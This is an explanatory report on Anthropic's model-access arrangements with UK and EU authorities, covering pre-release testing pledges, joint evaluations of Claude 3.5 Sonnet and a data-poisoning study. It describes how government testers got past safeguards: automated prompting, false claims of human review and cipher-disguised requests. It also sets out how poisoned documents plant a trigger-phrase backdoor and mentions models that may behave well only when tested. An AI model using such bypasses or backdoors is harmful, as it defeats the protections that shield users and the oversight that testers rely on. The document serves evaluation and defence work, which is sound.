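# Anthropic and the UK and EU authorities: model access, the 2025 memorandum and the EU Code of Practice

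## The authorities, their powers and what Anthropic had to offer them

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, deals with the British and EU authorities on different terms. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests Anthropic's models with the company's permission, often before their public release. AISI may see a great deal this way, but it cannot require Anthropic to show it anything. In the EU, the AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to require information from Anthropic. The Office can demand only what the Act lists, and mainly about models that the company has chosen to offer in Europe.

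Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company builds frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, and sells access to them. It says that such models could do enormous harm, but that it builds them because others will do so anyway and because a company at the frontier can study the strongest systems and help shape safety practice and policy. Dealing with governments is part of that rationale and also ordinary business prudence, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, welcomed it in a statement that appears in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that governments' capacity to measure and monitor AI models was critical to managing the risks.

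Neither AISI nor the AI Office trains frontier models, so officials who want to know what the next model can do before criminals or hostile states find out have to go to one of a handful of companies. Anthropic could offer them unreleased models, versions of those models without safeguards, records of how it had trained and tested them, and staff who could explain the records. It could also offer model credits, which are prepaid use of AI models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic combined for a new British laboratory on biological threats.

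### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It took over the staff and chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had built over the previous four months. Its job was to test new models before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI altogether. The government promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework". The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had been an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

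Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed the institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that "Security" better described a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), linked the change to economic policy, since the government wanted growth from AI and thought this required dealing with the risks. The research seems to have changed less than the name. The AI Security Institute still lists work on whether models behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves, and how people might keep control of a model that is somewhat misaligned. The list does not include bias, which the 2023 launch mentioned.

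Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in 2025. The memorandum is a written statement of shared intentions and is not legally binding. On 22 July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and distributed its functions among other ministries. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, said AISI would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On paper, this puts AISI closer to the centre of power than before.

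Its leadership changed in the same months. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), are now its directors. At the end of September, Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

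AISI is small for a government body but large for its kind. DSIT (2026) counted just over 100 technical staff in its annual report, issued eight days before the department was broken up. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still put the number of experts at "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Technical staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

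The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, and it has priority on public supercomputers in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times puts its government backing at £360 million, which is presumably a total over several years, since it would cover five or six years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million. How much that raises the annual budget depends on how many years it covers.

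The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money and was to receive about $10 million in 2026. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It also began as a body that tests models by agreement with their developers.

AISI has no power to compel companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in an opinion article, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that the institute cannot make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change that. DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. This is an achievement, but such agreements last only as long as both sides want them.

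A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that AISI has early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That may well be true, but it also means that AISI depends on companies wanting to deal with it, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. For work on weapons and hacking, there are also good security reasons to do this.

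Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a question from October 2025 about whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions in addition to its advisory role. A year later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" on AI. When Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026, AISI still had no such functions.

### The AI Office, the AI Act and ENISA

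The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, inside its directorate for digital policy. National authorities handle most enforcement of the AI Act, including its rules on AI in hiring and medical devices. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office.

Claude easily qualifies as a general-purpose AI model under the Act, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The Commission's guidelines add a rough test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, images or video.

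The Act sets two tiers of duties for companies that provide such models. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell the firms that build on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

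Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. These providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would.

A model falls under Article 55 by presumption once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold, which can be well before release. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Counting operations is useful because a company can do it in advance, before any testing. But the count is only a proxy for the ability that the law is meant to capture.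 Better training methods get more ability out of the same amount of computation.

Companies can show that they meet both sets of duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way.

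The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through a programming interface or other means, including source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to supply information or for supplying information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A developer that gives AISI incomplete information risks its reputation and perhaps the relationship, but faces no penalty under a law like the AI Act.

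The EU's powers also have a gap. The AI Act's main duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and the Act has no licensing system in which officials test each general-purpose model before release. If a company withholds a powerful model from Europe, or gives it only to a few chosen partners elsewhere, the AI Office may have little legal basis to act.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was set up in 2004 and helps member states protect their networks. It supports national incident-response teams, runs a database of software vulnerabilities and prepares certification schemes. The AI Act gives it a permanent seat on an advisory forum but no authority over the providers of general-purpose models. It would therefore want to know which flaws a model with strong hacking skills can find and how quickly defenders could fix them, whereas the AI Office would ask whether the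 provider has met its legal duties. To try the model before release, ENISA would have to ask the company, as AISI does.

### Kinds of model access

"Access" can mean several things, and what a tester is entitled to conclude depends heavily on which of them the company has granted.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the same chat window or programming interface that customers use. The tester gets a model trained to refuse certain requests, usually with separate filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. If it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the tester can't tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. The New York Times watched AISI staff ask a chatbot about a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. This kind of success proves that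 the safeguards can fail, but a failed attempt would have proved much less, because a more patient or skilful attacker might still get through. The product is also already on sale, so any finding comes after the public has had the same opportunity to get past the safeguards.

Early interface access removes that last problem. Testers use the same sort of interface days or weeks before release, while the developer can still fix a weakness or postpone the launch. But the developer may keep changing the model or its filters, in which case the results apply to a version that nobody will use. Testers may also have too little time to find a weakness. AISI's team needed about six hours to break the safeguards on one new version of ChatGPT, The New York Times reported, but a safeguard that takes experts three weeks to break would look sound in a one-week test.

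To find out what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests and which runs without filters. If this version cannot help with a dangerous task, that is much more reassuring than the same result from the ordinary version, although better prompting or extra software tools might still reveal more capability. If it can help, testers know what someone could gain by stealing the model or getting past its safeguards. AISI also needs the ordinary version to test how hard the safeguards are to get past, so a company that supplies only one version leaves part of the risk unmeasured.

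A developer also has internal documents on its training methods, its own test results, the design of its safeguards and past incidents. These can help settle questions that can't be settled by talking to the model, such as whether it saw the test questions during training, which would inflate its score, or whether it behaves well only when it notices a test. AISI studies the second possibility, which is hard to judge from answers alone; the model's written reasoning or training history would help. But the documents are the company's own account, and someone who reads them without running the model has to take the measurements on trust.

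How much of this material AISI gets is in dispute. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep the details of training secret, which would be in their commercial interest. In the EU, Article 53 obliges a provider to give the AI Office technical documentation on training and testing on request.

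## May 2023 to spring 2024: early access is promised to the UK and does not at first arrive

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed voluntary safety measures and risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then AISI. The statement contains no promise of access to any model.

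Nineteen days later, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in one sentence of *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said the access would help the government build better tests and understand what the systems could do.

Staff on both sides presumably worked out the promise, since Sunak himself had few dealings with Anthropic. He became a senior adviser to the company in 2025. The UK government's review of that appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records only one meeting with the company while he was prime minister, the May roundtable, apart from possible encounters at large events.

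### What the pledge left open

A company could keep Sunak's promise of "early or priority access", read literally, by offering either one. Early access suggests that officials see a model before the public does. Priority access might mean only that they are ahead of other outside researchers in the queue for a model already on sale.

He also named no models and gave no dates. "Models" could mean every future release, the next one, or whichever the company chose. He did not specify the depth of access either, and his wording would allow anything from a few days with the ordinary chat window to a month with a version without safeguards. He did not say whether officials could publish their findings, or whether a company would have to delay a launch if they found something dangerous.

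Outside readers noticed gaps in the pledge within days. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* pointed out that nobody had yet put it into practice, and doubted that early access would give the government enough warning even if they did. It proposed that companies report the computing power and test results for their largest models, ideally a month before training began and again a month before release. This would give officials earlier warning, along with information they couldn't get by using the model. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, with no law in place, the companies might end up shaping the government's approach to their own products.

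Over the following months the government described the pledge in stronger terms than Sunak had. By September the companies had committed to "deep model access", according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. A later Taskforce update, quoted in *On the UK Summit*, used the phrase "early and deeper access". The Taskforce added that it had been working since June "to secure this model access", so it evidently did not yet have all the access it had announced.

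The government was more careful when it turned the Taskforce into AISI that November. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described the June pledge as one made to the Taskforce and said the government "will seek" the same access for AISI.

On 5 November 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that the institute's experts had "already been working to privately test out" models from several developers, including Anthropic. It called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government. It did not say whether the models were already on sale.

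### The summit at Bletchley Park

The summit on 1 and 2 November seemed to settle when models would be tested. Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Dario Amodei welcomed AISI in the same press release and looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but did not mention testing before release.

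The session's published outcome is weaker than Sunak's summary. It is a statement by the British hosts, who chaired the session. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants, including Anthropic, "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that models should be tested for potentially harmful abilities both before and after deployment. But the statement does not require any company to hand a model to anyone, and it does not contain the word "access".

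It also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in its own country, which for Anthropic is the United States. Another clause preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. This gives Britain some standing, but no right to see a model before its release.

Six days after the summit, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for it, gave MPs a much firmer account. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that all nine companies invited had agreed to work with governments on testing "before they release the next generation of their models", which he expected in 2024. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed him on whether governments would get access, he conceded that the agreement was not binding and that in theory the companies could "renege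 and walk away from it tomorrow".

Clifford also said that the government was still negotiating formal access agreements with the three companies from the June speech. These were "hugely complex" because they had to cover commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The government wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. It was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let anyone holding them run it. It had also asked for access without logging, so that officials' questions would not be used to train a later model.

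Details of which models Anthropic had to share, and when, would have belonged in these agreements rather than in the summit statement. The agreements were still unfinished five months after the pledge.

### Claude 3 and the Politico report

At the start of 2024, AISI gave the impression that the arrangement was working. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* on 5 February that companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, and that AISI had begun to do so with "models from leading AI companies". *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the trade association techUK, gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. Hogarth's report does not name the companies, so techUK may have inferred these two from the list of companies at the summit.

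In March Anthropic released Claude 3, the kind of new model generation Clifford had told MPs to expect. AISI had not tested it beforehand.

Politico reported this in April. It also reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given AISI access to them. Only London-based Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the story in its newsletter. Some people at the companies feared that testing would leak their intellectual property or slow down their launches. Meta objected to answering to every country separately and regarded the American institute as its main partner.

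Ten months after the prime minister announced a commitment to early access, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Critics have often quoted the remark, usually without mentioning that Clark also said Anthropic was working with AISI on how such testing might be done.

It also fit poorly with Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), dated 25 March, the month of the Claude 3 release. In it, the company argued that its own safety tests were "insufficient" because a single private company decided how to run them and what to do about the results. It expected the law eventually to require outside testing before a developer could deploy a model widely. Until then, it wanted companies to do practice runs to find out which tests worked and could be carried out at reasonable cost.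 It saw governments as the natural testers for national security risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Anthropic promised to try out assessments by "government partners", but the agencies it named were all American.

A test of Claude 3 by AISI would have been just such a practice run.

### Why testing before release was difficult

AISI's own account bears Clark out on the difficulty. In the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers roughly its first year, the institute called it a key challenge to do rigorous work on tight timelines. It planned three levels of testing:

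| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

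A worrying result at one level would trigger testing at the next, so the models that most needed testing would also take the longest to test. During that time the developer would have a finished product that it could not sell. Clifford had anticipated this problem when he told MPs that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 in 2022 because it had no serious competitor at the time.

AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of each model. That would ease the time pressure, but nobody knew how similar the two versions had to be for the results from one to apply to the other. To save time, AISI wrote its tests and drafted its reports before a model arrived.

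AISI also came to want more than Clifford had asked for. He had been content with the model as the public would see it. After a year of practice, AISI thought it important to have a version without safeguards as well, to be able to switch filters on and off, and to have a way to train the model further. It also wanted to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results. An unreleased model without safeguards is among the most sensitive things an AI company owns, so this was a much bigger request than early use of a chatbot.

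AISI and the developers each had information to keep from the other. AISI gave each company and each pre-release test a code name, and restricted information to named staff. It did not want developers to learn its full methods, because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. It was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security.

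AISI was also short of staff. It had 23 technical researchers in early February 2024, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that month that it could not evaluate every model companies released. But a new generation of Claude would surely have been a high priority, and a lack of staff does not explain why Google DeepMind had provided a model and Anthropic had not. The obstacles make a delay understandable, but they excuse Anthropic less because it had had since June 2023 to prepare.

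### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

The Center for AI Safety originally presented the Politico story as a broken promise, and concluded that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took much the same view in *Safety first?* in May 2024, writing that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had committed to give AISI access before release, and that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it.

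Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had made any commitment. One had found no good source for it and suspected that Politico had misreported the story. Another replied that the companies had very likely made some kind of verbal agreement, given how plainly Sunak had announced one. Politico had asked the companies for comment, and none of those it quoted had denied making an agreement. A third reader thought the "agreement" might be only the summit's session on testing, which contained no specific commitments. The Center for AI Safety then rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to set out the evidence more clearly.

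The documents fit the sceptics' view better. The only published wording from June is Sunak's, and it allows "priority" access in place of early access. The summit statement records a shared aim. The people who believed there was a commitment disagreed about who had made it. Sunak named three companies in June, the Ada Lovelace Institute listed four, and Hogarth counted nine. These differences suggest that they were not all reading the same text.

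Anthropic's own publications of the time are consistent with this. In October 2023 it answered the government's questions about nine areas of safety in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The section on testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, mentions a nonprofit, a Stanford University project and a contractor that had evaluated Anthropic's models. It says that democratic governments should play a larger role, but does not mention any promise of early access for Britain. Anthropic's review of the Bletchley summit, written three days after Sunak's "historic agreement", covers the declaration, the scientific panel and the new institute, but not the testing agreement. By contrast, when Anthropic joined voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, it announced this itself in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) and quoted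 the part about internal and external security testing.

But a promise can count without being in writing. The British government told the public twice, and Parliament once, that it had an agreement with Anthropic. The second announcement was explicitly about testing before release, and Anthropic supplied a friendly quotation for the press release. If the company thought ministers were overstating the agreement, it could have corrected them. When it released Claude 3, it probably broke no published term, but it did fall short of what it had allowed the government to say on its behalf.

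The government shares the blame, because it wanted an achievement to announce at its summit and announced an agreement before the terms existed. UKTN (2023) noted that day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Labour, then in opposition, promised to make independent testing before release compulsory, but had not done so by November 2026.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) did not criticise the companies in public. Its *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, described "real engagement" from them and confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model. In April AISI had also tested models that were already public, which required no permission, and found that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards.

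The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that Parliament give AISI and other regulators the power to compel companies to provide their models, training data and documents, and to block releases that looked too dangerous. Two months earlier, Anthropic had predicted a narrower legal requirement that would come only after a period of experiment.

That experiment began soon afterwards, when Anthropic gave AISI its next model to test before launching it on 21 June 2024. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move. The practice became regular enough that people forgot it had started late. When Anthropic kept a later model from AISI in September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the company had left the institute out, overlooking Claude 3.

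## June 2024 to 2025: what AISI tested and what it found

Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test in June 2024. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that AISI had completed its tests and shared the results with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The two institutes had agreed that spring to work together. According to Hersey, the model was apparently the second that any company had submitted to AISI, and AISI planned to publish some of its results at some point.

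Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* adds only that AISI worked on a "near-final model". It includes none of AISI's findings. Anthropic's own policy required a full round of safety tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that. Anthropic ran a range of tests anyway and concluded that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm. It was probably an easy model to start with, since neither side had much reason to expect an alarming result.

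At the end of August, CAISI announced its own agreement with Anthropic in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jack Clark, who in April had called testing before release "very difficult to implement", now called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He also cited the AISI test as earlier work to build on.

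### The complaint about shallow access

Stein-Perlman (2024) questioned the value of the June test in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post written as the model came out, arguing that AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access". He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned it if AISI had been given more than the ordinary model. The model card also described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as "internal", which suggested that AISI could not use them. He warned that a tester with so little access could miss a dangerous ability that users would later find with more time and newer methods.

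This is an inference from what Anthropic left out, and it could be wrong. "Internal" may describe only who developed the techniques. But the inference seems reasonable, because Politico had embarrassed Anthropic over Claude 3 two months earlier, so the company had a strong incentive to mention any deep access it had given.

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from the same spring, sets out the principle behind the complaint, which is that a company should either switch off each safeguard for testers or argue explicitly that users won't be able to get around it. Google DeepMind had partly done this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving outside testers the model for several weeks and letting them turn the safety filters down or off.

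Commenters on that post gave two explanations for why companies shared so little. One, who had apparently worked on an earlier evaluation of an Anthropic model by the nonprofit METR, blamed ordinary disorganisation, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Once everything was set up, they wrote, sharing a model was "a button you click". Another commenter said they had talked to someone at an AI company who thought that outside evaluators were slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. That may have been true, but the argument is partly circular, because testers with less time and a more restricted model will find less.

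Neither Anthropic nor AISI is known to have replied directly about the June test. But in its essay on its first year of testing, AISI accepted the technical point when it said it wanted model versions without safeguards. It added that its own methods had "a long way to go" before they approached what a well-motivated attacker could achieve, and it thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

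### The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. AISI and CAISI had both tested it, and Anthropic received their findings before the release. The two institutes published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. It was the first time they had published results of parallel pre-launch tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

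The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, as the institutes then called themselves, is a rare full account of such a test. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They say they had access to a pre-release version for "a limited period" but do not give the number of days. They also do not describe testing a version without safeguards.

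In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command on an isolated computer, added the output to the record and sent it all back. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first adjusted their instructions and tools using a separate set of tasks, so that a poor setup would not make the model look weaker than it was.

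For comparison they used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Of these, only o1-preview was trained to reason at length before answering, and it seems to have been used only in CAISI's biology and hacking tests. The "best comparison model" in the other rows below was therefore not necessarily the best model on the market.

| Area | Institute | Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
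|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI | Five sets of multiple-choice questions | Below human experts on three sets, level on one, slightly above on one | Comparable on most |
| Hacking | AISI | 29 tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking | AISI | 14 tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Hacking | CAISI | 40 public competition tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| Software and AI development | CAISI | Nine tasks of improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% |
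| Software and AI development | AISI | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Software and AI development | AISI | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

In biology, only CAISI's results are public. AISI also tested the model but was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", presumably for security reasons. CAISI used 1,166 questions from a public benchmark on practical laboratory research and compared the model's results with a baseline from PhD-level experts. The model did much worse than the experts at planning gene-cloning work, correcting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them on tables, and did slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could write and run its own code. Testing it without those tools would have underestimated its abilities. None of the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons, so the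 published results do not measure the risk that most worries governments.

In AISI's hacking tasks, the model had to find a string of text hidden in a practice computer system. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which makes sense because an attacker can keep trying. Experts rated the tasks by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

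The apprentice-level scores of 36% and 29% differ by only one task, five of 14 against four. CAISI's result also differed by one task, but in the other direction, with 13 solved against 14, and CAISI called the difference smaller than its measurement error. In CAISI's set, no model solved any task that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. The clearest improvement in AISI's results was in exploiting software flaws at the non-expert level, where the upgraded model passed 82% of 17 tasks and the June version passed 59%.

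AISI also had a person help the model with three harder tasks it had failed. This was useful because a failure in an automated test may come from a badly worded instruction instead of a lack of skill. On one task, staff gave the model the right strategy and partly written code, and it still couldn't produce a working attack. On another, it understood the problem and made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. These failures seem to reflect real limits of the model at that time, though three tasks are a small sample.

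To test software and AI development, CAISI gave the model weak machine-learning programs to improve. A score of 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best human result. The upgraded Claude averaged 57%. The June version scored 48% according to the report's summary and 46% according to its detailed results. The upgraded version's lead was not statistically significant.

AISI's general reasoning score suggests a bigger jump, with Claude at 47% and GPT-4o at 35%. Much of the gap comes from one group of tasks, on working out the profit from various activities, where Claude scored 87% and GPT-4o 37%. Without that group, Claude's lead falls from twelve points to about five. AISI also acknowledged that it had run some tasks fewer times than intended and may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

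In the fourth area, safeguards, both institutes found that people could routinely get past the protections they tested, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

US AISI's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the findings as "preliminary". US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a short time, and expected users to find better ways of using the model and of defeating its safeguards. They had also spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost, and a bigger budget might have improved the model's performance. They tuned their tools mainly for the two Claude models, so the results help in judging whether the upgrade was dangerously better than its rivals but are a poor guide to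 which product was best. AISI's hacking tests left out social engineering, malicious software and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Taken at face value, the published scores show a modest upgrade with no sudden jump in dangerous ability. Anthropic could have told the public roughly as much, but the public would have had to trust the company's own account.

### What Anthropic opened up and changed in 2025

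In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which set stricter protections than earlier models had needed. These included Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers. AISI and CAISI spent much of their effort that year trying to defeat these filters.

The fullest account of this work is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September. It is also the nearest thing to an answer to the complaint about shallow access. By then, Anthropic wrote, it was giving government testers:

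- models with every degree of protection, from none at all to the full set, including versions not trained to refuse;
- prototypes of safeguards before they went live;
- documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and exactly which content it prohibited;
- the classifiers' scores, so that testers could see how suspicious a filter had found each attempt.

This access goes well beyond what Stein-Perlman thought AISI had in 2024, and beyond what he praised Google DeepMind for. Testers could now work through the protections one at a time, and the two sides were in touch every day during critical phases. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports this account, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both provided the "in-depth model access" it needed, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details". The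 complaint was therefore out of date by September 2025, at least for work on safeguards. That doesn't show what AISI had received in June 2024, and Anthropic said the relationship had begun with "initial consultations" and deepened over time.

Anthropic also listed what the testers had found. They had got past early classifiers with false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic said it had patched this. They had disguised harmful requests with ciphers, and Anthropic improved its detection. One attack worked across many kinds of request and evaded the usual detection methods. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack. The testers had also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using that system's latest successful attack to strengthen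 the filters when it wrote the post.

The account of AISI's access is well supported, because AISI and Anthropic both described it. The fixes are described specifically enough to be credible, and AISI welcomed the post that lists them, but only Anthropic has said that it made them. Anthropic gave no dates for individual fixes and no figures on how often attacks succeeded before and after, and it did not separate AISI's discoveries from CAISI's. Its broader statement that the two institutes had "materially improved the security of our systems" may well be right, but Anthropic gave no measurement of the improvement. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed record of successful attacks would help attackers.

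### Poisoned training data

In October 2025 AISI and Anthropic published a study that outsiders could check much more easily. They worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to study data poisoning, in which someone plants text online in the hope that an AI company will train a model on it. The planted text can create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a user's message contains a particular phrase.

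Researchers had usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of its training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. The first author, Alexandra Souly, is an AISI researcher.

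Anthropic described the main experiment in its own post. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The team also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. It trained every combination three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models. It then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random their answers were.

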